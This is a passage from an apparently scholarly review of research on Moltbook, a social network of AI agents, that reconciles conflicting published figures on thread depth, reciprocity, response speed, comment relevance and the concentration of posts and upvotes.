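Many harmful comments appear under harmless posts. Only 29.8% of toxic comments and 19.9% of malicious ones are under a post with the same label, compared with 61.0% of safe comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that much of the harm comes from the commenters and has little to do with the post, but their comparison doesn't account for how rare toxic posts are. If comments landed on posts at random, and posts had the same mix of labels as the data as a whole, about 3% of toxic comments would be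 under a toxic post. The actual share is nearly ten times that, while the share of safe comments under safe posts is only about 1.6 times what chance would give. Toxic posts seem to attract toxic comments, or the classifier tends to give the same label to texts on the same subject.

Upvotes aren't clear evidence that agents reward harmful content either. The ten accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1, but agents rarely downvote anything. Across the whole site, the ratio is 163 to 1 for posts and 786 to 1 for comments.

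## Reply depth, reciprocity and speed of response

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6% of Moltbook threads contain no replies to comments. De Marzo and colleagues find such replies in 86.8% of the discussions they measured. The two results are compatible because thread size strongly affects this kind of measure.

### Measuring a thread

Suppose an agent called Ada posts about losing its memory between sessions. Bo and Cy each comment on the post. Ada answers Bo, and Bo replies once more. Bo's first comment and Cy's comment have a depth of 1, Ada's answer has a depth of 2, and Bo's second comment has a depth of 3. Comments at depth 2 or more are nested. The thread has these properties:

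- **Mean comment depth** is the average over all comments, here (1 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.75.
- **Maximum thread depth** is the depth of the deepest comment, here 3.
- **A flat thread** has only comments at depth 1. This thread isn't flat.
- **Reciprocity** is the share of directed links between agents that are mutual. If a link means that one agent has answered another at least once, there are three links: Bo to Ada, Cy to Ada and Ada to Bo. Two of the three have a link in the other direction, so reciprocity is 67%.

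Some papers count depth from 0, so the maximum depth of 4 that Zhang and colleagues report is 5 on this scale, the same as in Holtz's data.

### Flat threads and nested ones

In Holtz's launch data, the mean comment depth is 1.07, and 93.5% of comments have no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 444,668 of the 519,297 threads with comments are flat, while about 0.5% reach depth 3. De Marzo and colleagues measured discussions with 25 to 99 comments, excluding flooded posts. The median maximum depth of these discussions is 3, and only 13.2% are flat.

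A single thread can match both Holtz's figures and those of De Marzo and colleagues. Suppose a post has 30 comments: 28 direct replies to the post, one reply to one of those comments (depth 2), and one reply to that (depth 3). The mean depth is (28 + 2 + 3) / 30 = 1.10, and 28 of the 30 comments (93.3%) have no reply. But the thread isn't flat, because its maximum depth is 3.

Thread size explains most of the remaining difference. A thread is no longer flat once it has one nested comment, and a longer thread has more chances to contain one. If every comment after the first had a 7% chance of being nested, a thread of *n* comments would be flat with probability 0.93<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 86% for three comments and 12% for 30. The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus has two commenters, so this rate would produce a high share of flat threads.

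Nested comments, which reply to other comments, make up about 7% of all comments in Holtz's data, 6.6% in Ayan's and 5.5% in the corpus up to 10 February used in *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2026). The share is higher among early comments in the Observatory Archive, at 11.2% by Zhang and colleagues' count.

Discussions get wider as they grow, but hardly any deeper. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that depth grows with the number of comments to the power of 0.1, so a discussion with four times as many comments is only about 15% deeper. They also find that direct replies to a post grow in proportion to thread size, as on Reddit, and suggest that agents and people thread their conversations in similar ways. Proportional growth doesn't establish this, because it means only that direct replies are a constant share of comments,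 and that share could be 93% on one site and 34% on the other.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared five Moltbook submolts with five subreddits on similar subjects, such as m/philosophy and r/philosophy. On average, 6.4% of comments are nested on Moltbook and 66.3% on Reddit. The gap is at least 43 percentage points in every matched pair.

### What missing comments do to these figures

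To recover nested comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues recrawled only about 1.4% of their threads with comments, so the true share of flat threads may be well below 85.6%. If a quarter of the seemingly flat threads were each missing one nested comment, the share would fall to 64%.

*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found a mean maximum thread depth of 1.38 in an Observatory Archive snapshot that ends on 4 February. Almost none of the threads go beyond depth 2, which implies that about 62% are flat (depth 1). The 85.6% figure comes from a different corpus that covers a much longer period, so the difference may also reflect a change in behaviour.

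Missing comments affect mean depth much less. If a crawler lost half of the nested comments, a mean of 1.07 would fall only to about 1.04, because most comments are direct replies either way.

Ayan reports a mean depth of 1.03, but the paper's own count implies a mean of at least 1.066 (0.934 × 1 + 0.066 × 2), because 93.4% of comments are at depth 1 and the other 6.6% are at depth 2 or more. Perhaps 1.03 is an average over threads rather than over comments. Ayan's suggestion that token-minting posts made threads look unusually shallow in earlier studies is unlikely to be right, because Holtz's data end before the minting surge and have about the same share of nested comments as Ayan's.

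### Whether authors come back

In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the post's author comments in only 8.6% of threads. They write in their abstract that 91.4% of post authors never return, but that figure is a share of threads, not of authors. An agent that answers comments under only one of its ten posts would count as absent nine times. The missing nested comments can also hide an author's return, because authors usually answer commenters at depth 2.

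Zerhoudi and colleagues compare the 8.6% with a range of 30% to 40% on Reddit. They cite a paper describing a large Reddit dataset for this range, but don't say which communities or thread sizes it covers. Thread size matters because an author has little to answer when a post attracts only one generic compliment.

They also describe 39.5% of threads as "parasitic", meaning that one agent other than the author wrote more than half of the comments. This includes every thread whose only comment is by another agent. Monologues, in which such an agent leaves at least five comments, are better evidence that one account has taken over. They occur in 58,747 threads (11%), and some are cases of comment flooding.

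Zhang, Chu and colleagues searched nested comments for phrases that challenge an earlier comment, such as "source?" or "disagree", because a challenge gives the earlier comment's author a good reason to return. On Moltbook, 1.8% of the challenges got a reply from anyone, compared with 58.8% on Reddit. The challenged author came back in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook and 40.9% on Reddit. In m/philosophy, they found 171 challenges among 1,520 nested comments, and two of the challenges got a reply.

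The phrase search is less precise on Moltbook, but correcting for this only narrows the gap and doesn't close it. A more basic concern is that the paper gives 7.9 million posts by 17 February, more than three times the total the platform itself reported for late March. Duplicate records are the most likely reason. They would inflate the totals but wouldn't change the percentages if all kinds of record were duplicated equally often.

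The few challenged agents that did return often made a substantive correction. In a controlled test, Zhang, Chu and colleagues also found that an agent has to see the criticism itself, not just a notification, to answer it. Both results suggest that agents can answer criticism but rarely come across it, which is plausible for a program that reads the feed on a timer and moves on. Moltbook later told agents to answer replies first. That may be why the distribution of maximum reply depth has two peaks in De Marzo and colleagues' eight months of data but had only one at launch.

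### Reciprocity from 1% to 20%

Published reciprocity figures for Moltbook differ by a factor of 20.

| Source | Period | What makes a link from A to B | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | A answers a post or comment by B | 19.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 January to 10 February | A answers a post or comment by B | 13.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | A answers a post or comment by B | 4.1% |
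| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | A interacts with B (no exact definition) | 3.3% |
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | A comments on a post by B | 2.7% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 28 January to 8 February | A comments directly on a post by B | about 1% |
| Eziz | 28 January to 4 February | A answers B within one thread | 1.0% of pairs |

Some of the variation comes from counting pairs rather than links. If a share *p* of connected pairs is mutual, the share of links that are mutual is

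*r* = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

because a mutual pair has two links and a one-way pair has one. Eziz's 1.0% of pairs therefore equals 2.0% of links, and Holtz's 19.7% of links equals 10.9% of pairs. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that 18,855 of 1,151,825 directed pairs are reciprocal, which would be 1.6%. Their 3.3% is correct if 18,855 is the number of mutual pairs, each with two links.

The later corpora show lower reciprocity, and their longer observation windows can't explain this, since more time gives agents more chances to answer each other and should raise reciprocity. Rapid growth could lower it, because newcomers may receive comments before they write any. But Ayan calculated reciprocity week by week and found it steady at about 2.7%, including in the launch period that Holtz covers.

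The definition of a link is a better explanation. Under Ayan's definition, Ada's answer to Bo creates no link back, because it isn't a comment on a post by Bo. Two agents can exchange many replies in one thread and still have only a one-way link. The same is true of *Let There Be Claws*, whose data contain no nested comments. The two highest figures come from studies that include answers to comments.

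Nested comments could make this much difference in Holtz's data. The network has 6,899 mutual pairs and the data include about 8,000 nested comments, so answers inside threads could have created nearly all of the pairs. But Eziz's snapshot is a reason for caution, because it has about 30,000 nested comments and only 1,621 pairs that answered each other within a thread. Applying both definitions to one complete corpus would settle the question, but none of these papers does so.

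Zhang and colleagues use the broad definition and still get a low figure, probably because the Observatory Archive lacks most comments from those days. If a crawler keeps a random share *s* of all links, each reciprocated link it keeps has only an *s* chance of still having its counterpart, so measured reciprocity falls to *s* times the true value. Keeping 30% of the links would reduce Zhu and colleagues' figure from 13.6% to 4.1%. Missing nested comments may also have lowered Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure.

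### Human baselines

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% reciprocity figure with 22% on Twitter and 30% to 60% in other online communities. The Twitter figure is the share of follower relationships that are mutual. Following someone takes one click and lasts until the user cancels it, while a reply has to be written each time. If the 22% is a share of pairs, it corresponds to 36% of links being reciprocated. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't say what counts as a link in the 30% to 60% range or how long the observation lasted.

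Zhu and colleagues provide a much better comparison because they built both networks the same way. Reciprocity is 31.0% on Reddit and 13.6% on Moltbook. Their Reddit data cover seven days in December 2025, compared with 15 days for Moltbook, and the Reddit network has about 200 times as many members. Both differences should make two Reddit users less likely to answer each other within the window, so the real gap may be larger.

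In a paper published in August 2026, Di Ciocco and colleagues compared six months of activity on Moltbook with six months on early Reddit. They counted the patterns of links among groups of three accounts, but didn't give an overall reciprocity figure. The pattern more common on Moltbook was an agent commenting on two others that neither answered it nor interacted with each other. Most other patterns, including those with a mutual link, were more common on Reddit.

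This method gives the busiest accounts far more weight than others. An agent that comments on *k* others can form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 groups of this kind. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the score for how concentrated outgoing links are in one account implies that a single agent had commented on about 17,600 others. That agent alone could form about 155 million groups. The pattern counts may therefore reflect a few mass commenters more than the typical agent.

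In the same data, 23% of the agents that posted also commented at some point, close to the 25% on early Reddit. This casts doubt on another explanation for low reciprocity, that most agents post and never comment.

### Time to the first comment

Agents usually respond faster than people do, but the measured times vary even more than the reciprocity figures.

| Source | Last day covered | Median time to first comment | First comments within a minute |
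|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 24 seconds | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | 16 seconds | 90.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 February | 47 seconds | not reported |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 55 seconds | 52.3% |
| Ayan | 29 March | 18.5 minutes | 6.8% |

(Zhu and colleagues measure the time until a post produces its first link between two agents, which will usually be the first comment.)

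Zhu and colleagues report a median time to first comment of 10.7 minutes on Reddit, which is longer than on Moltbook. The average is longer on Moltbook, at 4.1 hours compared with 2.6 hours on Reddit, because some Moltbook posts get their first comment very late. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus, 7.5% of first comments arrive after more than a day.

The ordinary heartbeat is too slow to produce medians under a minute. Posts in Holtz's data have about eight comments on average. If eight agents on the original four-hour schedule each commented at a random point in their cycle, the median wait for the first comment would be about 20 minutes, or 2.5 minutes on a 30-minute schedule. Most of the early first comments therefore probably come from accounts that check for new posts continuously.

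Nobody has explained the gap between 55 seconds and 18.5 minutes. Ayan's corpus runs 20 days longer, but most of its comments date from the weeks that both corpora cover. Missing posts can't account for the gap either. Zerhoudi and colleagues' percentages imply about 277,000 posts with a comment in the first minute, while Ayan's imply about 42,000. Ayan's crawl missed about 170,000 posts, so even if every one had received a comment within a minute, Ayan's data should still contain about 107,000 such posts.

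Incomplete threads could make a first comment look later than it was, but mainly in large threads, which are too few to shift the median this much. Ayan's figure is the outlier, since Zhu and colleagues' data also imply that well over 100,000 posts received a response in under a minute. The discrepancy could come from a different subset of posts or an error in handling timestamps, but neither paper describes its calculation in enough detail to check.

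Fast responses also make coordinated accounts harder to identify. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) defines a coordination episode as several agents acting on the same post or comment within a short time. Unconnected programs that all monitor the list of new posts would meet that definition. The paper reports that posts with such episodes have 506% more early engagement than similar posts without them, but a post needs a burst of engagement to qualify.

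Attention to a post fades quickly. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median post has half of its links within three minutes, compared with nearly two hours on Reddit. The last new link comes after 1.95 hours, compared with 6.7 hours on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues measured how much a post's comment count grows in each half hour and found that this growth rate is proportional to the post's age to the power of −1.23. A ten-hour-old post therefore grows about one seventeenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. They give this as one tenth, which would be right for an exponent of −1. The curve is similar for posts from each month between February and August, and resembles earlier results for Twitter.

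### Fast response or silence

Eziz separates two questions that an average response time mixes together: whether a comment ever gets a reply, and how quickly the reply comes if there is one. For any time limit *h*,

*q*<sub>*h*</sub> = *π*<sub>*h*</sub> × *φ*<sub>*h*</sub>

where *q* is the chance that a comment gets a reply within the limit, *π* is the chance that it gets one at all during the observation period, and *φ* is the share of those replies that arrive in time. For five minutes, the values are 9.42% = 9.61% × 98.06%. If every reply were instant, *q* would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Almost all of the room for improvement is in getting agents to reply at all.

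On Moltbook, the median reply to a comment takes 4.55 seconds. In six subreddits, mostly about programming and data, 36.2% of comments get a reply, and the median reply takes 39 minutes. A Moltbook comment that has no reply after five minutes will almost certainly never get one, while many Reddit replies arrive later than that. Replies on Moltbook rarely lead to further replies. A comment at depth 1 receives 0.153 replies on average, and one at depth 2 receives 0.008.

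Because of a gap in the archive, nearly all of the comments in the paper's "first week" date from 2 to 4 February. About 97% of the replies are in submolts that Eziz classes as social or casual, including m/general. In philosophy submolts, only 1.8% of comments get a reply, and the median reply comes after 103 seconds.

The speed of the replies also raises doubts about whether they are conversation. The fastest 10% take up to 3.67 seconds and the median is 4.55 seconds, so 40% of reply times fall within 0.88 seconds of each other. A script with a fixed delay would produce that pattern more easily than agents reading comments of different lengths. Few of the replies can be from post authors answering commenters on their posts, because every such exchange would create a mutual pair, and there are only 1,621 mutual pairs for 21,430 answered comments.

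Some accounts may be replying to themselves, and Eziz doesn't exclude these replies. Zhang and colleagues, who used a slightly later version of the same archive, report that 8.0% of replies are from agents to their own content. If "replies" means all comments, that is about 27,600, compared with roughly 38,700 nested comments in their data. Some of the 27,600 will be agents commenting directly on their own posts, so the number of nested comments that are self-replies is unknown.

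Eziz suggests that limited memory and a weak tendency to return to old threads could explain why agents reply quickly or not at all, but notes that feed ranking, rate limits or agents working in batches could also produce this pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which comments each agent saw and chose not to answer.

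## Whether comments address the posts they answer

Depth and reciprocity measure where a comment sits and who answers whom, but not what it says, so every comment in a flat thread could still be about the post. Zhang and colleagues list "88.8% shallow comments" as a sign that interaction on Moltbook is hollow, but that figure is the share of comments attached directly to a post, which includes both thoughtful replies and advertisements.

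Researchers have measured relevance by checking whether comments share words with the posts above them, how similar their embeddings are, and whether one text argues for or against the other. The studies' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. Ayan concludes that agents are "demonstrably reading" what they answer, while *Interaction Theater* and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that talk past each other.

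### Shared words

*Interaction Theater* compares each comment with its post using Jaccard similarity, the share of their distinct words that appear in both, after removing very common words such as "the" and "my". In an invented example, one agent posts "My memory resets when the session ends" and another comments "I keep my memory in a file". This leaves *memory*, *resets*, *session* and *ends* in the post, and *keep*, *memory* and *file* in the comment. They share one of six distinct words, so the similarity is 1/6, or 0.17. The comment "Write everything down before you shut down" is just as helpful but scores 0, the same as "Great insight!".

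Two texts can also share a word by chance, especially on a site where many posts are about memory. The paper's specificity score is therefore the comment's similarity to the post it answers minus its average similarity to ten random posts. If the first comment has an average similarity of 0.02 to the random posts, its specificity is 0.15.

In a sample of about 50,000 post-comment pairs, 56% of direct comments share no content word with their post. The paper's abstract says 65% share no "distinguishing" vocabulary, which presumably also includes comments that overlap with their own post no more than with random posts. Longer comments are more specific, but the typical comment is short.

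Only 27% of nested replies share no content word with the comment they answer, compared with 56% of direct comments and the posts they answer. Nested replies also have a higher average Jaccard similarity (0.095 compared with 0.024), but text length could explain some of that difference. A comment with ten content words, all taken from a post with 50, scores only 0.2, while two comments with ten content words each can score up to 1. Length can't explain the drop from 56% to 27% as easily, because a short comment offers fewer words to match than a long post. Agents seem to stay closer to the text when they answer a comment, although the agents that write nested replies may simply be more capable.

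Zerhoudi and colleagues give the average Jaccard similarity between a direct comment and its post as 0.69% in one section and 3.2% in another, without explaining the difference. The second figure is closer to the 2.4% in *Interaction Theater*. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that comments share almost no vocabulary with posts, but a low Jaccard score doesn't necessarily mean that. If a comment has 20 distinct words and the post has 100, a score of 3.2% means that they share nearly four words, almost a fifth of the comment. Some of those may be words like "the", which the paper doesn't mention removing. At 0.69%, they would share less than one word.

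### Similarity in meaning

Embeddings can detect a relevant comment even when its wording differs from the post's. Ayan used them to compare 50,000 real pairs, each a conversational post and a comment on it, with 50,000 random pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.182 for the real pairs and 0.117 for the random ones (p < 10<sup>−300</sup>).

The tiny p-value makes chance an implausible explanation, but it doesn't show that the difference is large, because with this many pairs even a difference of 0.005 could be highly significant. The size of the effect depends on how widely the scores vary, which Ayan doesn't report. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.15, a real pair would score higher than a random pair 62% of the time, compared with 50% if comments were unrelated to their posts.

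The average similarity of 0.182 could also come from a mixture in which a fifth of comments average 0.44 and the rest are no closer to their posts than random comments. Ayan finds the gap at every comment depth and in each of the 15 busiest submolts, so a single unusually attentive community can't explain it, but each submolt could still have the same mixture.

The comparison also does not show that agents read the posts, because the random pairs come from the whole site. An account that pastes the same crypto advertisement under every post in m/crypto would beat this baseline without reading anything, and so would a bot that leaves Spanish greetings under Spanish posts. Pairing comments with random posts from the same submolt would be a fairer test.

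Comment flooding may make ordinary comments look less relevant than they are. If half of the sampled comments were formulaic replies from flooded threads, and those replies were only as similar to their posts as random pairs are, the other half would have an average similarity of about 0.25.

*Interaction Theater* repeated the comparison with a different embedding model and also found that comments are modestly closer to their own posts than to random ones. Among comments that share no content word with their post, 29% (16% of the whole sample) still show meaningful specificity by this measure, although the paper doesn't define "meaningful". Around 40% of all comments share no content word with their post and aren't specific in meaning either, so the 65% in the abstract probably overstates how many are irrelevant.

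### What a language model makes of the comments

In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 2,000 post-comment pairs into six categories. It labelled 28.0% of the comments spam, 22.2% off-topic, 16.7% self-promotion, 13.2% substantive, 11.5% on-topic and 8.2% generic affirmation. One substantive comment asks how a payment network copes with partial outages, in reply to a post boasting of the network's speed. An off-topic one responds to a complaint about vague roadmaps with thoughts on "the nature of digital existence".

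The sample deliberately contained 500 comments with high word specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity, so these percentages don't describe Moltbook as a whole. In the high group, 62% of comments were substantive or on-topic. Based on the overall figures, the share in the other two groups combined was about 12%. If 35% of all comments on the site resembled the high group, the site-wide share would be about 30%. It would be lower if the high group contained only the most specific comments.

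As a check, Claude Opus 4.5 rated 200 of the pairs and chose the same category as the first model for 66.5% of them. Both models come from the same company and may make the same errors, and the paper reports no human ratings.

A comment can also be loosely on topic without addressing what the post is about. Chakraborty and colleagues observed that people tend to comment on the specific event or experience in a post, whereas agents on Moltbook often turn similar subjects into discussions of what it means to be an AI. Such a comment might still count as relevant in an embedding comparison.

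Relevant comments may also repeat each other. In 20,000 posts with at least five comments, *Interaction Theater* measured the share of each comment's words that hadn't appeared earlier in the thread. That share fell from 82% for the second comment to 32% for the fifteenth and 10% for the thirtieth. The decline is weak evidence that the agents repeat each other's ideas. Some decline is inevitable because later comments in any long thread reuse common words, and the paper has no human threads for comparison. The 10% figure also comes only from threads with at least 30 comments, where flooding is most likely.

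### Argumentative relations

Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier that Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues had trained on public debates and social media conversations. It sorts pairs of texts into four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | One text supports the other | 34.18% |
| Rephrase | One text restates the other | 1.26% |
| Conflict | The texts disagree | 0.01% |
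| No relation | No argumentative connection | 64.55% |

The paper also describes the last group of comments as having no connection in content to the posts, but a comment can respond well to a post without supporting or disputing it. "Which file do you keep it in?" does this in reply to a post about memory, as can a joke, thanks or a welcome to a new agent. On the other hand, the 34% for inference may include empty agreement such as "So true". The paper reports no test of the classifier on Moltbook text.

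The figure for conflict is almost certainly too low. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to detect open hostility towards another agent, and found it in 3.6% of comments under non-hostile posts and 13.7% of comments under hostile ones. Open hostility should be rarer than disagreement, yet even the lower rate is 360 times the conflict rate. Their model may flag too much, since they checked its accuracy only on a different task, recognising minting posts. But Zhang, Chu and colleagues also found plenty of challenging phrases when they searched for them in m/philosophy. A classifier trained on human debates might miss disagreement that opens with praise, and language models often phrase their objections that way.

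The gap between 3.6% and 13.7% is also some evidence that comments address the posts they answer, because generic comments would be equally hostile everywhere. But a hostile submolt or a spam campaign could produce the same gap.

According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, conversations stall because, further down a chain of comments, the second comment in a pair is more often unrelated to the first or a rephrasing of it. They count 320,074 pairs of a first and a second comment, but only about 75,000 of their threads have any nested replies. Busy threads with many chains may explain the difference, but some pairs could also be neighbouring comments that both answer the post, which there is no reason to expect to argue with each other.

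They also argue that accounts posting every second or two can't be tailoring comments to posts. But a program can run several language model calls in parallel, so speed alone doesn't rule out tailored comments.

On these measures, about 30% to 50% of comments have a recognisable link to their post. The share is about 30% by the judge's labels and 35% by the argument classifier, while about 51% of comments are specific in either words or meaning. All three figures are shares of comments, so mass commenters influence them heavily. In a crawl that appears to be one of the three behind *Interaction Theater*, nine accounts wrote 40% of the comments. The typical agent may therefore address the post more often than these figures indicate.

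### Whether agents change in response to each other

An agent may answer a post well without being influenced by it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* uses embeddings of posts up to 8 February to test whether agents' later posts change.

Its first test compares the average embedding of the first half of each agent's posts with that of the second half, for agents with at least ten posts. The two halves usually differ only modestly, and agents don't move in a common direction or towards the site-wide average. The busiest agents change least, partly because an average over more posts is less noisy.

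The second test is about votes. It takes ten consecutive posts by an agent and finds the centre of the three with the highest scores and the centre of the three with the lowest. It then measures how the agent's next ten posts move relative to these centres:

net progress = Δ<sub>bottom</sub> − Δ<sub>top</sub>

Net progress is the change in an agent's distance from the centre of its unpopular posts minus the change in its distance from the centre of its popular ones. A positive result means that the agent moved towards what was popular. Suppose an agent's poems do well and its trading tips don't. If its next posts are 0.05 closer to the poems and 0.03 further from the tips, net progress is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08. The real values centre on zero and look almost the same as when the researchers shuffle the scores among the posts.

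This test may have had little difference to detect, because more than half of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus have no upvotes. An agent's "best" and "worst" posts may therefore differ by one vote or none.

The third test compares the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on a post with the 20 it made afterwards. On average, the later posts are no more similar to the post it commented on than the earlier ones are, and the results are largely the same for random posts from the same day. Agents need at least 40 posts to be included, and the average author in the data had about seven, so the test covers only very active accounts, which are the most likely to be scripts. A single comment is also likely to have only a small influence on the next 20 posts, and nobody has run the test on Reddit users. The results make a strong effect on these accounts unlikely, but the distributions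 overlap, so the test could have missed a small one.

Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about votes. They compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the agents' profile descriptions, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of the agents. They attribute the drop to social reward.

However, the paper reports no comparison with shuffled scores, and similarity might have fallen anyway. Many agents begin with an introduction, which naturally resembles their profile, and the paper also finds that similarity declines over an agent's first week regardless of votes. Both averages are also below the median of 0.49 it reports for texts paired with random profiles, so its similarity figures may not be comparable with one another. The shuffled test is better evidence, despite its limits.

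*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* also includes a small direct experiment, in which the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Thirty got no comments. Of the 15 that did, only five had comments naming any account or post, and only one had valid recommendations. Comments without recommendations could still have been relevant, such as one saying "I'm new here."

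Some agents react to what they see. Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts about MBC-20 in submolts that weren't meant for crypto, and 305 of them complained about it, including one by an agent whose feed was "90% JSON blobs". Agents can react this way without changing much in the long run. An OpenClaw agent repeatedly gets the same standing instructions, and what it reads on Moltbook may be gone by the next session unless it saves a note. In line with this, Dube and colleagues trace patterns in agents' posts to the way OpenClaw assembles their input. On the small wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied, agents readily copied names and spellings they could see, which also suggests that an agent's current input matters more than its past encounters.

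## Concentration of posting, upvotes and karma

A few accounts dominate Moltbook, but different accounts often lead in posts, upvotes and karma. The account with the most karma has only four posts. Published Gini coefficients for Moltbook range from 0.60 to 0.99, partly because they measure different quantities across different sets of accounts.

### The Gini coefficient and silent accounts

The Gini coefficient compares every value with every other value:

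G = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| / (2n²m)

where n is the number of values and m is their mean. Suppose five agents have 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 upvotes, a mean of 2. The differences between all pairs add up to 38, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the top is 76. The bottom is 2 × 25 × 2 = 100, and G is 0.76. Without the three zeros, the mean is 5, the top is 16 and the bottom is 40, so G is only 0.40, although the upvotes themselves haven't changed.

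In general, if a share s of the values is above zero and those values have a Gini of G<sub>+</sub>, then

G = 1 − s(1 − G<sub>+</sub>)

Posting looks more concentrated when silent accounts are counted. Ayan reports a Gini coefficient of 0.746 for posts among the 172,738 agents that posted. Li and colleagues report 2.6 million registered accounts in mid-February. If Ayan had included that many accounts, counting the additional ones as having no posts, the Gini would have been about 0.98.

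*The Lobster Tank* includes silent accounts in its Gini coefficient for comments written, which is 0.975. The paper contrasts this with about 0.65 for Twitter, but 73.2% of its agents never commented. Among those that did, the Gini is about 0.91.

### Who posts

In Ayan's corpus, the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of posts. The median agent posted three times, 28.7% of agents posted once, and the busiest agent posted 10,235 times, or about once every nine minutes for two months. Ayan gives the same 31.7% for conversational posts alone. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, since mostly different agents write conversational and other posts.

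Posting was also very unequal after the launch rush. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May. The most active tenth wrote 78.1% of the posts.

Holtz and Ayan both describe activity with a power law, in which the share of agents with y posts is proportional to y<sup>−α</sup>. Holtz finds α = 1.70 for posts and comments together, and Ayan finds 1.72 for conversational posts only. The close match is weaker evidence than it would be if both had counted the same thing. With an exponent of 1.7, there are about 50 times as many agents with 10 posts as with 100. Ayan concludes that the inequality was in place within the first week and then remained stable.

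The power law also greatly overestimates how many agents wrote thousands of conversational posts. Roughly 38,000 agents wrote at least two, the level at which Ayan's fit begins. If their post counts exactly followed a power law with this exponent, well over 100 of them would have written more than 3,000 posts, but Ayan gives "over 3,000" as the total for the single busiest agent.

### Who receives upvotes

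Upvotes are more concentrated than posts. *Let There Be Claws* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, with the top 1% of accounts receiving 97.0% of upvotes. The figure for posts seems to include accounts that only commented. Among accounts that posted, the paper's breakdown of posts per author implies a Gini of around 0.4. Excluding accounts that never posted would hardly change the upvote figure.

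Much of this concentration comes from a few accounts. Without the top 16, the Gini coefficient for upvotes drops from 0.992 to 0.837. One post has 886,840 upvotes.

Other early data show similarly extreme concentration. Li and colleagues report that Wang, Luo and Bai (2026), in *Toward AI Agent Behavior Research*, found that the top 10% of posts had 96.64% of all upvotes. In a crawl of 98,353 posts that ended on 2 February, upvotes per post had a Gini coefficient of 0.979, and two authors received 44% of the upvotes.

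Zerhoudi and colleagues find much less inequality in upvotes between posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.776 in their text and 0.779 in a figure. At that level, the top 10% of posts can have at most about 88% of the upvotes, so the 96.64% share can't be true of their corpus. Among the 46.1% of their posts with any upvotes, the Gini is about 0.51.

The vote counts also conflict. Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus includes the early days covered by *Let There Be Claws*, but its highest count is 7,858. Its 1.3 million posts have 3.2 million upvotes in total, while the averages in *Let There Be Claws* imply at least 4.4 million for about 20,000 posts. Moltbook may have removed inflated votes between the two crawls, or the later corpus may lack those posts or have recorded them before most of the votes came in. In each case, the most extreme early figures are a poor guide to how agents normally vote.

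The measured concentration also depends on which posts are included. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for upvotes in a corpus of 28,683 posts. That corpus evidently contains far fewer ignored posts than Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus, since its median post has 8 upvotes and theirs has none.

| Source | What is counted | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| *Let There Be Claws* | Posts per account | 0.601 |
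| Ayan | Posts per agent that posted | 0.746 |
| Holtz | Posts and comments per active agent | 0.839 |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | Upvotes per post | 0.68 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Upvotes per post | 0.776 or 0.779 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Upvotes per agent | 0.901 or 0.931 |
| *Let There Be Claws* | Upvotes per account | 0.992 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Karma per agent | 0.966 or 0.935 |

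Agents that arrived early have far more upvotes. In *Let There Be Claws*, the first quarter of agents to post averaged 1,692 upvotes and the last quarter averaged 1.9. The medians, 21 and 1, better represent typical agents because a few huge totals don't affect them. The paper notes that early agents also had more days to collect votes and less competition, so the gap doesn't prove that early popularity caused later popularity.

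### Comparisons with human platforms

Few published comparisons between agents and people use the same unit for both. Holtz compares the Gini coefficient for posts and comments with national income inequality, and *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* compares comments per post with published participation figures for online courses and Stack Overflow.

De Marzo and colleagues make two like-for-like comparisons between Moltbook and Reddit. The power-law exponent for comments per post is 2.22 on Moltbook and 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. For subscribers per community, it is 2.40 on Moltbook and 1.86 on Reddit. A higher exponent means that very large values are rarer. These exponents imply that discussions with at least 1,000 comments are about 17 times rarer than discussions with at least 100 on Moltbook, but only five to eight times rarer on Reddit. The largest discussions and communities are therefore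 less dominant on Moltbook than on Reddit, contrary to the usual description of Moltbook as more unequal than any human platform.

This result depends on leaving out the flooded posts and, for subscribers, the five default submolts. De Marzo and colleagues also find that a pure power law isn't the best fit for comments per post over the full eight months.

### Karma without upvotes

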